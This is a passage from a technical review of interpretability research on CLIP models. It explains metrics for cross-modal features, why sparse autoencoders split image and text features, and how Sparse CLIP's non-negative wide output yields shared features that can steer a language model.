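The score depends on the test data as well as the feature. Suppose a soccer feature responds equally strongly to soccer in pictures and in text. If 3% of the test images but only 1% of the test texts are about soccer, the feature will also score 0.75. Testing on images paired with their own captions reduces this problem.

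A feature with a modality score of 0.5 may still respond to different things in images and text, because the score doesn't compare their content. One Sparse CLIP feature ends training with "conjunctivitis", an eye inflammation, as its text concept, but some of its top pictures still show eye makeup. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model may have trouble telling makeup from inflamed eyes.

### Clarity

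Clarity, which Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures how similar a feature's pictures are to each other. Take the $n$ images that activate a feature above a small threshold, and let $e_j$ be the embedding of image $j$ from a separate image encoder. The feature's score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\cos(e_j,e_k)$$

If a feature has three images with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its Clarity is the average of those similarities, 0.7. A model's Clarity is the average Clarity of all its active features.

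Qin and colleagues used the original CLIP image encoder for the embeddings. On the 800,000 MetaCLIP images, the sparser version of Sparse CLIP scored 0.557, compared with 0.509 and 0.450 for two published SAEs. The dataset's baseline was 0.422, so these differences are larger than they would seem if the scale started at zero.

Clarity uses no text, so an image-only cluster can score as well as a cross-modal feature, or even higher. Photos from a single soccer match look very much alike, whereas a good Messi detector should respond to images that look different, such as a portrait, a cartoon and a childhood photo. Clarity also counts every image above the threshold equally, and Qin and colleagues set that threshold at only 0.001, so a feature that responds strongly to Messi and very weakly to many other things could get a low score.

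Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several measures of this kind on SAEs trained on vision models, including the Monosemanticity Score, which resembles Clarity but gives more weight to strong activations. They also built a predictive test in which a language model reads captions of small parts of five top images, along with the feature's activations, and writes an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on five other top images and five random ones.

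The established measures did not agree with each other or with this test. But the test mixes top and random images, which is another practice that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* criticises. This mix leaves out the near misses, such as other soccer players, that would show whether an explanation is too narrow.

### Tests for an entity detector

Among tens of thousands of features, some will seem to match a concept by chance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that making a sparse autoencoder larger improved its best matches even when its weights were random. So tests of a proposed Messi detector should use pictures and text that weren't used to find it. Each test below would expose a different kind of mistake.

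| Test | A unit that would fail |
|---|---|
| Other people of the same kind | A soccer feature that happens to have Messi in its top pictures |
| Varied pictures of the person | A feature for his team's shirt |
| The name alone | An image-only feature |
| Matched image-text pairs | A feature that responds to unrelated things in pictures and text |
| Intervention | A feature that tracks Messi but has no effect on what the model does |

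For the first test, the best comparisons are images of other players in the same shirt, pose and stadium. Messi should activate the feature clearly more than any of them, although an entity detector can also respond weakly to people associated with him.

The second test should include pictures of Messi in a suit, as a child and in drawings, none with his name written in them. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) note in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to its fur, and a person detector could likewise depend on a beard or a shirt. Editing pictures can separate these possibilities. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. For Messi, one edit could change the face and keep the shirt, and another could do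 the reverse.

The third test gives the text encoder the name "Lionel Messi" with no picture. The comparison texts should include other players' names, "soccer player", and words with similar spelling, such as "messy". When a name has two meanings, short sentences help separate them. A Ryan Gosling detector should respond to "Ryan Gosling at a film premiere" but not to "a gosling on a pond".

The fourth test uses pictures with their own captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues include this kind of agreement in their bridge score, which compares pairs of SAE features. The score multiplies one feature's activation on an image by another's activation on the matching text, averages the product over many pairs, and then multiplies the average by the similarity of the two features' directions. For a single coordinate of Sparse CLIP, the average product is enough:

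$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\text{img}}\,a_i^{\text{txt}}$$

If 10 of 10,000 pairs are about Messi, and the feature has a value of 1 for those pictures and captions and 0 for everything else, the agreement is 0.001. Shuffling the captions at random would lower the expected agreement to 0.000001, so the feature's activity in the two inputs is closely linked. For a feature that responds to pictures of dogs and sentences about taxes, the agreement would be close to zero, because few pictures of dogs have captions about taxes.

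The last test changes the features directly. Qin and colleagues connected Sparse CLIP to a language model and asked it to name the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they set the features most active for the correct label to zero and raised those for another random label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one, though raising many features by a large amount made the model produce abnormally long answers. This is good evidence that the features affect the output, but the labels were ImageNet categories, not named people.

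For a person, the same test could start with the match between a picture and a caption. Sparse CLIP's similarity is a sum over coordinates, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated separately. If the Messi coordinate is 0.4 in a picture's length-one vector and 0.5 in the caption's, it contributes 0.2 to their similarity. Setting that coordinate to zero should weaken the match between Messi's photos and his name much more than it weakens the matches for other players. If it doesn't, the feature may still detect Messi, but the match must depend on other features.

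## Why do sparse autoencoders find mostly single-modality features?

The shared embedding of an ordinary CLIP model often has only 512 coordinates, and most of them mix several concepts. Researchers looking for a Messi detector therefore usually train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings and test its features instead of the coordinates. Most of these features are active for pictures or for text but hardly ever for both, so they don't qualify as cross-modal.

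Papadimitriou and colleagues found mostly single-modality features in four models: CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and AIMv2, an autoregressive model (one that learns by predicting the next piece of its input). They trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written captions. Some features had modality scores around 0.5, but these had little energy, their term for average activation. Almost all the energy was in features that respond to one modality.

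The balance of pictures and text in the training data doesn't explain why most features are single-modality. In tests of seven mixes, from five pictures per text to five texts per picture, SAEs trained mostly on pictures learned more image features, but the most active features stayed much the same.

### Bridges between features

These models still match pictures with captions, so their image features and text features must be connected. The bridge score, described earlier, measures this connection for two features, $p$ and $q$. If $a_{i,p}^{\text{img}}$ is the activation of $p$ on picture $i$, $a_{i,q}^{\text{txt}}$ is the activation of $q$ on its caption, and $d_p$ and $d_q$ are the two feature directions, then

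$$B_{pq}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,p}^{\text{img}}\,a_{i,q}^{\text{txt}}\right)(d_p\cdot d_q)$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 picture-caption pairs are about bananas. An image feature has a value of 0.5 on each banana picture, a text feature has a value of 0.6 on each banana caption, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Together, the two features add 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.15, to the similarity between each banana picture and its caption. Since 1% of the pairs are about bananas, the bridge score is 0.01 × 0.15, or 0.0015. The bridge scores for all pairs of features add up to the average dot product between the reconstructed pictures and their reconstructed captions, so each score measures how much two features contribute to the match.

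In CLIP, Papadimitriou and colleagues found a text feature for "banana" connected to several image features, for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up. Some image features, such as one for surfboards, connect to a group of related descriptions. A model could represent Messi in the same way, with one feature for his photographs connected to another for his name. Together they would let the model match the name to the face, though neither would be a cross-modal detector.

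### Rare features and random seeds

An SAE may also fail to find a person's feature at all. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. To compare two SAEs, they paired the features one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity between paired directions. The average similarity, which they call stability, was only 0.16 for all 4,096 features, but 0.92 for the 512 most active features in each run.

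Those 512 features account for about 99% of the total activation. They include common concepts such as "red" and "two women", which every run needs to reconstruct the embeddings well. Features for yaks or Valentine's Day hearts can be just as coherent, but they reduce the total error so little that a run may not learn them.

A feature for one person is likely to be in this unstable group. Each embedding has length one, so if one in 10,000 is about Messi, an SAE that reconstructs nothing of those embeddings adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error. The lack of a Messi feature in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for him. A Messi feature from a single run should also be checked against other runs. COCO is a poor place to look for him because its captions describe scenes and rarely name anyone.

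This instability also makes it harder to match SAE features between checkpoints. A feature may be present at one checkpoint and missing at the next only because of the random seed.

### The modality gap

The split arises partly because image and text embeddings often occupy separate regions of the shared space. Liang and colleagues reported this separation, called the modality gap, in 2022, according to *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025). *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding in COCO for one CLIP model. The same model still picked the correct match from 256 candidates 71% of the time.

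A simple case shows how a model can have both a large gap and good matching. Suppose every image embedding is the sum of some content $x$ and a fixed offset $u$, and every text embedding is the sum of content $y$ and another offset $v$. If the offsets are at right angles to the content, then

$$(x+u)\cdot(y+v)=x\cdot y+u\cdot v$$

The offsets add the same number to the similarity of every picture with every caption. In CLIP's loss, this multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Removing a gap of this kind therefore would not lower the loss.

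An SAE, however, has to reconstruct the offset along with the content. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the strongest single-modality features in their SAEs were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and were never active together. These features were in effect variants of a constant that marks an input as a picture or as text.

The step that keeps only the strongest features can exaggerate the split further. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Many directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, even though the features were active for only one modality. Suppose a banana feature has a value of 0.30 for banana pictures and 0.24 for banana captions, and the step keeps only values above 0.27. The feature keeps its value for pictures but drops to zero for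 captions, so its modality score is 1, even though its original value was only a fifth lower for captions.

### One concept, two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the image and text directions for a single concept also differ. They trained separate SAEs on images and on text. For each of 65 COCO object categories, they chose the image feature that best distinguished pictures with the object from those without it, and the text feature that did the same for captions. The mean cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the two directions was 0.511.

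This gives a mean cosine similarity of 0.489. Take two directions of length one with exactly that similarity, about 61 degrees apart, and place the first axis halfway between them:

$$\text{image}=(0.863,\ 0.505),\qquad \text{text}=(0.863,\ -0.505)$$

If the SAE uses a single feature, the best direction is halfway between the two vectors, at $(1,0)$. It reconstructs both vectors as $(0.863,0)$, which leaves a squared error of $0.505^2$, or about 0.26, for each. In general the error is $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity. With two features, one for each direction, the error is zero. Training the SAE only to reconstruct therefore favours the split, as long as it has enough features.

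An SAE with too few latents has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge the closest ones, which may belong to different concepts. For instance, the image directions for two dog breeds could be closer to each other than either is to the text direction for its own name. A smaller SAE is therefore not a reliable way to get cross-modal features.

Some of the measured distance between image and text features probably comes from the SAEs. Lee and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on the same modality with different seeds and compared features whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.6. The mean distance was about 0.17 within a modality and 0.56 between image and text. If the errors in separate runs are independent, correcting for them would lower the image-text distance only to about 0.47. But for the features most stable across runs, the top 5% in each modality, that distance was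 about 0.27.

The comparison across the 65 categories has another source of error. The best image feature for "sink", for example, might respond to whole bathrooms, while the best text feature responds to the word. These features would differ in direction partly because they represent different things.

Stable features may also really be better aligned. Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training aligns a concept's two directions more strongly if the concept appears often. Papadimitriou and colleagues' results show that common features are also the stable ones, so this stronger alignment would explain the smaller distance. A rarely pictured person's two directions would then be further apart. However, this explanation covers only the pull between matching pairs. Wrong captions can also put strong pressure on a rare concept whenever a similar one is in the same batch.

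### Shared content and separate offsets

The same two vectors can also be described exactly with three features. The first, $(1,0)$, represents the content that image and text share. The second, $(0,1)$, is active only for pictures, and the third, $(0,-1)$, only for text. Each input then needs two active features instead of one, which is a disadvantage in an SAE that limits how many can be active.

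This description is much shorter if many concepts have the same offset. For 1,000 concepts, the SAE would need 1,000 shared features and two offsets, instead of 2,000 single-modality features. If every concept has its own offset, the description is no shorter than one using single-modality features. The average distance of 0.511 is compatible with either case.

Dhimoïla and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between image and text embeddings is more than one constant offset, but that a common set of modality features can account for much of it. Subtracting the average from each modality removed almost all the distance between the two averages. But it hardly changed a broader measure of how differently the embeddings are spread out, which went from 0.679 to 0.686 for CLIP. Removing all the single-modality features found by their modified SAE reduced this measure to 0.355.

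### Forcing features to be shared

Some researchers change the SAE's training so that a picture and its caption activate the same features. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, add a penalty for each matching pair. If $z_j$ and $w_j$ are the activations of feature $j$ for the picture and for the caption, the penalty is

$$\sum_j\sqrt{z_j^2+w_j^2}$$

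The penalty is 2 if the picture and caption each activate a different feature at strength 1, but $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, if they both activate the same one at that strength. During training, the method also switches off the same random set of features for both inputs, so both can activate only the features that remain.

On CLIP embeddings, this gave more features that respond to both modalities and fewer that never respond at all. Kaushik and colleagues also tested how well the SAE activations alone could match ImageNet pictures with class names. Accuracy rose from 30.3% for a standard SAE to 37.3%, but the original CLIP embeddings scored 68.6%, so the SAE activations still lack much of the alignment between images and text.

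They also prove that if a split set of features reconstructs $n$ matching pairs exactly, so does another set in which the picture and caption of every pair share an active feature. This second set needs at most one more active feature per embedding. But it may need $n$ extra features in total, one for every pair, and the proof doesn't show that these would represent concepts like "banana" or "Messi".

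Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a concept shared by both modalities should have the same average squared activation in each, which they call the Iso-Energy Assumption. Their aligned SAE has a small reward for similar activations on a picture and its caption. It also chooses features by matching pursuit, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) applied to SAEs. Matching pursuit picks the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. In one example from that work, a picture of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may first activate features for their own modality and then a shared zebra feature.

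Dhimoïla and colleagues tested whether the reward makes SAEs learn shared features that aren't in the data by building artificial embeddings from known features. When the image and text directions of each concept differed, the standard and aligned SAEs recovered the true activations about equally well, with average similarities of 0.83 and 0.81. When the directions were identical, the standard SAE scored only 0.29 and learned false single-modality features. The aligned SAE scored 0.52, which was better but still far from perfect. A standard SAE can therefore split concepts by modality even when the data contains no such split.

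In the worked example, two separate features give a total reconstruction error of zero, but the picture and caption activate no feature in common. With one shared feature, the total error is 0.51, and the product of the two activations is $0.863^2$, or 0.74. In the simplified model that Lee and colleagues analyse, the reward for shared activation outweighs the added error only if its weight is above 0.51/0.74, or about 0.69. Dhimoïla and colleagues use a different encoder and scale the activations differently, so this threshold doesn't apply directly to their method, but theirs is also sensitive to the weight. Below about 0.0001 the reward had almost no effect, and above 0.001 some features became active for every input.

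### Matching separate SAEs afterwards

Lee and colleagues avoid this trade-off by leaving the two SAEs separate. After training, they measure the correlation between each image feature's activation and each text feature's activation over matching image-text pairs. They then match the features one to one to maximise the total correlation. This only renumbers the text features, so the feature directions and the reconstruction error stay the same.

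The comparison of methods used embeddings from one CLIP model and matched pictures with text using only their SAE activations. In the last column, a category counts as matched if the feature that best detects it in pictures has the same index as the one that best detects it in captions.

| Method | Reconstruction error, COCO | Correct caption ranked first, COCO | ImageNet accuracy | Categories matched, out of 65 |
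|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% | 16 |
| One SAE with the Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% | 18 |
| One SAE with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% | 5 |
| Two SAEs matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 29 |

Matching afterwards gave the best overall result, but it still failed for 36 of the 65 categories. The comparison is also unfair to Dhimoïla and colleagues' method, because it adds their reward to an ordinary SAE that keeps the K largest activations instead of one that uses matching pursuit.

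One-to-one matching may also be too strict. In a test with a single run of each method, an alignment that could mix features ranked the correct caption first for 25.5% of pictures, compared with 18.7% for one-to-one matching. This fits the many-to-many bridges that Papadimitriou and colleagues found. But a mixture of features is harder to name and test than a single feature, which is a disadvantage for anyone looking for a person detector. Matching also depends on seeing the concept in enough pairs, so the correlation would be unreliable for a person who appears in only a handful.

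### How much of the split is in the model?

Dhimoïla and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the choice of SAE matters. They compared several types on the same CLIP model, so the differences in their results come from the SAEs. They measured the share of the total bridge score that involves at least one cross-modal feature, rather than only single-modality features. This share was about 25% for matching pursuit without the reward and 81% with it. It was 49% for BatchTopK, the type that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, and 66% for an SAE that keeps the K largest activations. When they made the SAEs eight times as wide and allowed more active features, the share was above half for every type.

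These figures depend on a generous definition of "cross-modal". Dhimoïla and colleagues include any feature that gets between 5% and 95% of its average squared activation from images, so a feature can get 19 times as much from images as from text and still count.

They also tested whether the model needs the single-modality features. They removed these features from the aligned SAE's reconstructions and measured how often a picture or caption was still matched to its partner among 256 candidates. The rate stayed at 96.4% for the larger OpenCLIP model but fell from 88.2% to 76.0% for the smaller original CLIP, so some of the removed features must have helped with matching in the smaller model. The image-only features they show include one for sports and one for famous figures, and the text-only features include one for "name-dropping".

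Yan and colleagues studied the coordinates of a CLIP model without an SAE. They removed the 426 coordinates that responded most strongly to images relative to text, which lowered accuracy on an image classification task from 77.6% to 75.0%. Removing 426 random coordinates lowered it to 75.7%, so the image coordinates were only slightly more specialised than the rest. They also found that methods for making features sparser and easier to interpret tend to make them more specific to one modality.

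SAEs don't always separate images and text so sharply. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports exploratory tests on LLaVA, which is built on a language model. For most of the classes examined, images and text for the same class shared some of their strongest SAE features.

Most features in a standard SAE are therefore single-modality, but not everything the model represents is. The embeddings have a modality gap before anyone trains an SAE, and some concepts probably have different image and text directions. But a standard SAE can learn separate image and text features for a concept even when the two directions are identical, so finding separate features for Messi's face and his name wouldn't show that CLIP represents them separately. Most of the sparse features in Sparse CLIP, which learns them together with its encoders, are cross-modal.

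## How does Sparse CLIP make one feature readable in both image and text?

Qin and colleagues made CLIP's output sparse during training, instead of training an SAE on a finished model. They first tried adding parts of an SAE to CLIP's training, including the reconstruction loss and the rule that keeps only the K largest activations, but found that two simpler changes were enough.

### A wider, non-negative output

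Sparse CLIP adds a ReLU after each encoder's final projection, so that no output is negative, and makes the projection much wider. In the large version, the projection has 55,296 coordinates, 72 times the usual 768. Each encoder therefore ends much like the first half of an SAE, but it has no decoder, and training still uses CLIP's contrastive loss instead of a reconstruction loss.

Without a ReLU, a model with two coordinates could separate soccer from dogs by giving soccer pictures and captions the vector (0.71, 0.71) and dog pictures and captions the vector (−0.71, 0.71). The similarity of a soccer picture and a dog caption is then −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the model has separated the topics. But both coordinates are active for both topics, and the similarity is zero because the two products cancel.

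When no coordinate is negative, every product is zero or more. The products can't cancel, so their sum is zero only if the picture and the caption have no active coordinate in common. The vectors (1, 0) for soccer and (0, 1) for dogs have no negative values and give the same similarities as before. Now the first coordinate stands for soccer and the second for dogs.

Most image-caption pairings in a batch are mismatches, and training lowers their similarity. In a non-negative model, it can do this only by reducing the activity that unrelated images and captions share, so each input tends to end up with few active coordinates. A wider output allows more inputs to have no active coordinates in common. If every input has 260 active coordinates, roughly the number in the sparser version of Sparse CLIP, an output of 768 coordinates can hold only two inputs that don't overlap, while an output of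 55,296 can hold 212.

### Why pictures and captions share coordinates

The loss also encourages the model to use the same coordinate for images and captions. Each coordinate adds the product of its image value and its caption value to the match score, so a coordinate that is always zero for captions contributes nothing.

Image-only activity also lowers the similarity between a picture and its caption, because CLIP rescales every vector to length one. Suppose a picture has a value of 3 in a soccer coordinate and 4 in an image-only coordinate, and its caption activates only the soccer coordinate. The picture's vector has length 5, so rescaling reduces its soccer value to 0.6, and the similarity with the caption is 0.6. Without the image-only activity, the similarity would be 1. The logit scale, which multiplies all similarities, can make up for some of this loss, but only up to its cap.

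This means that shared features usually help more than image-only ones, though it doesn't rule the latter out. Image-only features lower all of a picture's similarities at once, which makes the model less confident and reduces the loss when no caption is a clear match. A shared feature should also respond to the same content in images and text, since a coordinate that responded to dog pictures and tax captions would raise the similarity of many wrong pairs.

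### The link to matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is an older method that approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. When applied to photographs of faces, it found features that each covered one region of the face, whereas a method that allows negative values found features with no clear meaning.

For contrastive learning, the table has a row for every possible picture and a column for every possible caption. Each entry records how often the two occur together, adjusted for how common each one is. *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows that learning from image-text pairs amounts to factorising this table. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove that forbidding negative outputs turns the problem into NMF, which minimises

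$$\|\bar A-F_VF_L^{\top}\|^2,\qquad F_V\ge 0,\quad F_L\ge 0$$

Here $\bar A$ is the adjusted table, and each row of $F_V$ or $F_L$ holds the features of one picture or caption, weighted by the square root of its frequency. Take two soccer pictures, two dog pictures and two captions for each topic, where either soccer caption is equally likely to go with either soccer picture, and likewise for dogs. Then

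$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0.5&0.5\\0&0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad F_V=F_L=\begin{pmatrix}0.71&0\\0.71&0\\0&0.71\\0&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

Two non-negative columns, one per topic, reproduce the table exactly.

More generally, Wang and colleagues assume that every matching pair comes from a hidden class $c$, such as soccer or Messi. One best solution then has a coordinate for each class, with the value

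$$\frac{P(c\mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}$$

for an input $x$. The formula is the same for pictures and captions, with the classes in the same order, so coordinate 7 stands for the same class in both encoders. Rare classes get large values. If one pair in 10,000 belongs to the Messi class, a picture with a 90% probability of belonging to it has a value of 0.9/0.01, or 90.

The proof needs several assumptions that real captions meet only roughly. Within a class, the caption must be independent of the picture. If the class is Messi, "Messi lifts the World Cup" would have to be as likely for a photo of him taking a free kick as for one of him holding the trophy. Narrower classes make this more plausible, but they also mean more classes, and the model needs at least as many coordinates as classes. The features are sparse only if most inputs belong to few classes. The theorem also uses a "spectral" loss,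 which penalises the squared similarity of wrong pairs, whereas CLIP's loss measures how similar each correct pair is relative to the wrong pairs in the batch.

Wang and colleagues prove, for a single kind of input, that this solution is the only one, apart from the order and scale of the coordinates, only if every class has at least one example that belongs to no other class. With two kinds of input, a coordinate's values could double for pictures and halve for captions without changing any similarity, which would move its modality score from 0.5 to 0.8. Rescaling to length one limits this freedom in Sparse CLIP, but the theory alone doesn't predict evenly balanced features.

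Experiments on images alone fit the theory fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, adding a ReLU left about 90% of coordinates at zero for each picture, compared with almost none before. In another test, Wang and colleagues used the ten classes to decide which pictures matched, and about ten coordinates had most of the activity. A drawback is that some coordinates were never active for any picture, in one case 86 of 512.

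Timing and width may also matter. Yan and colleagues added a small non-negative network to an already trained CLIP model and kept the output at 1,024 coordinates. The resulting features were much less sparse than those of an SAE on the same model.

### Trials on 15 million pairs

Before the full run, Qin and colleagues tested their design on a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They trained each version from scratch for 30 passes over about 15 million image-text pairs from MetaCLIP. They measured accuracy by zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the class name that best matches a picture without having trained on labelled examples of the classes.

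The ReLU and the extra width improved accuracy only when combined. At the original width of 512, adding a ReLU lowered accuracy. With the ReLU in place, accuracy rose as the output became wider, while the number of active features levelled off, so the active share kept falling. Without the ReLU, widening did not improve accuracy, and every coordinate stayed active. This makes sense because a wider linear projection only spreads the same information over more coordinates, and the model needs the ReLU to compute something new with them.

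Qin and colleagues then compared the ReLU with two other ways of making the output sparse: an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations, and TopK, which keeps only the K largest activations (here 512). Both cut the number of active features sharply from the start of training, whereas with the ReLU it fell gradually. The ReLU version was clearly the most accurate. They think that early sparsity limits what the model can learn. A TopK version that started with a large K and slowly reduced it would test this directly.

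Wang and colleagues also found that a ReLU worked better than an L1 penalty, but their penalty failed in the opposite way, leaving only 0.03% of the values at zero, compared with about 70% for the ReLU. A penalty's effect depends on its strength and on the rest of the model, so neither result shows that L1 must fail.

Third, a lower cap on the logit scale gave fewer active features. Qin and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. One possibility is that a lower scale requires larger differences in similarity to separate captions equally sharply. A difference of 0.05 at a scale of 100 has the same effect as 0.125 at 40 or 0.25 at 20. Without negative values, the main way to increase the difference is to reduce the overlap between the features of mismatched inputs. However, accuracy fell substantially at a cap of 20.

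### The full run

For the full run, Qin and colleagues trained a larger vision transformer, ViT-L/14, on all 2.2 billion MetaCLIP pairs for about six epochs. They made two sparse versions, with caps of 50 and 40, and compared them with a dense baseline.

| | Dense baseline | Sparse, cap 50 | Sparse, cap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active per input | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six general tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
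| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Single objects cropped from COCO pictures | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| COCO, right caption ranked first | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |
| COCO, right picture ranked first | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |

On average, the sparse models classify pictures about as well as the dense one while using a few hundred coordinates per input. The cap-50 model's small lead comes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fooled an earlier classifier. The dense baseline is slightly ahead on the other five general tests, at 76.6 to 76.4.

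Both sparse models are worse at matching whole COCO scenes with their captions, the sparser one more so, but both are better at naming single objects cropped from those scenes. Qin and colleagues suggest that sparsity and the lower cap make the model focus on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things. If so, the sparse models may represent a portrait of Messi better than a crowded match, though nobody has tested this on named people.

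Some or all of the gains may come from added parameters rather than sparsity. The wider projection has about 42 million weights and makes the image encoder 14% larger, and Qin and colleagues don't establish how much this contributes. The trial without a ReLU doesn't answer the question, because the extra weights could do little in that model. A better test would compare Sparse CLIP with a dense model that has the same number of additional weights in its other layers.

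Memory limits the width of the embeddings, because CLIP compares every picture in a batch with every caption and needs the whole batch's embeddings to do so. At two bytes per number, the embeddings of 32,768 pictures take up about 50 megabytes if each has 768 coordinates, and 3.6 gigabytes if each has 55,296. Qin and colleagues could not widen the embeddings by more than a factor of 72 on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

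### The finished features

Most features in the sparser model respond to both images and text. Using the same measure, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) respond to only one.

A feature's image and text concepts don't always match exactly. One feature responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mainly the names of cities. Qin and colleagues see this pattern in many of the geographical features. Other features are more specific, including one that responds only to the soccer player David Beckham.

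On MetaCLIP pictures, Sparse CLIP scored higher than two published SAEs on Clarity, which measures how similar a feature's pictures are to each other. One SAE comes from *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a set of tools for studying vision models. The other is Gytis Daujotas's SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, a picture generator. Both were trained on ImageNet pictures, so the MetaCLIP test might put them at a disadvantage. But the sparser Sparse CLIP model also scored higher on ImageNet, with 0.559 against 0.519 and 0.521. The ImageNet baseline was 0.485.

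Other differences are harder to dismiss. The *Prisma* SAE uses activations from layer 11 of a smaller CLIP model, whereas Sparse CLIP's features are the final output of a larger one. The *Prisma* SAE is also less sparse. It has about 1,008 active features for each MetaCLIP picture, compared with 281 in Sparse CLIP, and each feature in use is active for about 3.7% of the pictures on average, compared with 0.6%. A feature that responds to more pictures will usually have lower Clarity. The fairest comparison would use an SAE of similar sparsity, trained on the final embeddings of Qin and colleagues' dense baseline.

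An SAE also has a harder task than Sparse CLIP. It has to reconstruct everything in the activity, including details that no caption mentions, while Sparse CLIP only has to represent what helps match pictures with captions. Joseph and colleagues report more than 500 active features per image patch in their SAEs, and 122,631 per whole image in Daujotas's.

Qin and colleagues note that findings about their sparse models don't transfer directly to existing dense ones, which may spread a concept such as Messi over many coordinates.

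### Steering a language model

If a feature is shared, a word should be enough to find the coordinate that controls the same concept in a picture. To test this, Qin and colleagues connected the sparser model to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through a small two-layer network called an adapter. They kept Sparse CLIP fixed and trained the adapter first, then the adapter and the language model together on 2.5 million pictures with questions and answers. The combined model did about as well as one built on the dense baseline. It scored higher on two benchmarks, including 70.6 against 67.2 on questions about diagrams, and almost the same on the other two.

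Sparse CLIP edits a picture's features by putting the name of a concept through the text encoder and finding the coordinates it activates most. Those coordinates are then changed in the picture's vector before it reaches the adapter. In one example, this made the model describe a dog as a cat. In another, setting the features for "password" to zero kept the model from mentioning it.

In the larger test on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the researchers set the correct label's features to zero and raised those of another label chosen at random, then measured how close each answer was in meaning to the two labels. The answers moved further from the correct label as the researchers changed more features and raised the new ones more strongly.

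The answers also moved towards the new label. At high strengths, however, they drifted in unintended directions, and changing more features sharply increased the number of abnormally long answers, which Qin and colleagues count as corrupted. They settled on a strength of 2.0 with one or two changed features, which steered the model well and caused little corruption.

The test zeroes the old concept's features and raises the new concept's features together, so it can't show how much the zeroing contributes by itself. The answers moved further from the correct label when the new features were stronger, which suggests that the new concept was partly displacing the old one. Raising the same number of unrelated features would show how much of the effect depends on which features are raised.

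SAE features can steer models too. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,322 of 12,000 features tested in a late layer of CLIP's image encoder clearly affected which words the model matched with a picture. About 100 could shift all the probability to a single concept. But those SAEs were trained only on pictures, so the researchers had to change each feature and see which words became more likely. In Sparse CLIP, the text encoder picks out the features directly.

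## How did features change while Sparse CLIP was trained?

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a feature found at one checkpoint usually has no automatic counterpart at another. But Sparse CLIP's coordinates keep the same numbers across checkpoints. Qin and colleagues used this to ask whether cross-modal features begin as separate image and text features that later merge. They also asked whether the concept a feature represents changes during training.

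### Five checkpoints

The researchers examined the sparser of their two large models at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. At each checkpoint, they collected the words and pictures that activated each feature most, as they had done to name the finished features. The model processed about 13.2 billion image-text pairs over roughly six passes through the data, so the checkpoints are far apart.

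| Share of training | Pairs processed | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 billion | 0.06 |
| 3% | 0.40 billion | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.3 billion | 0.6 |
| 30% | 4.0 billion | 1.8 |
| 100% | 13.2 billion | 6 |

By the first checkpoint, the model had processed a third as many image-text pairs as the original CLIP's dataset contains. The last two checkpoints are 9.2 billion pairs apart.

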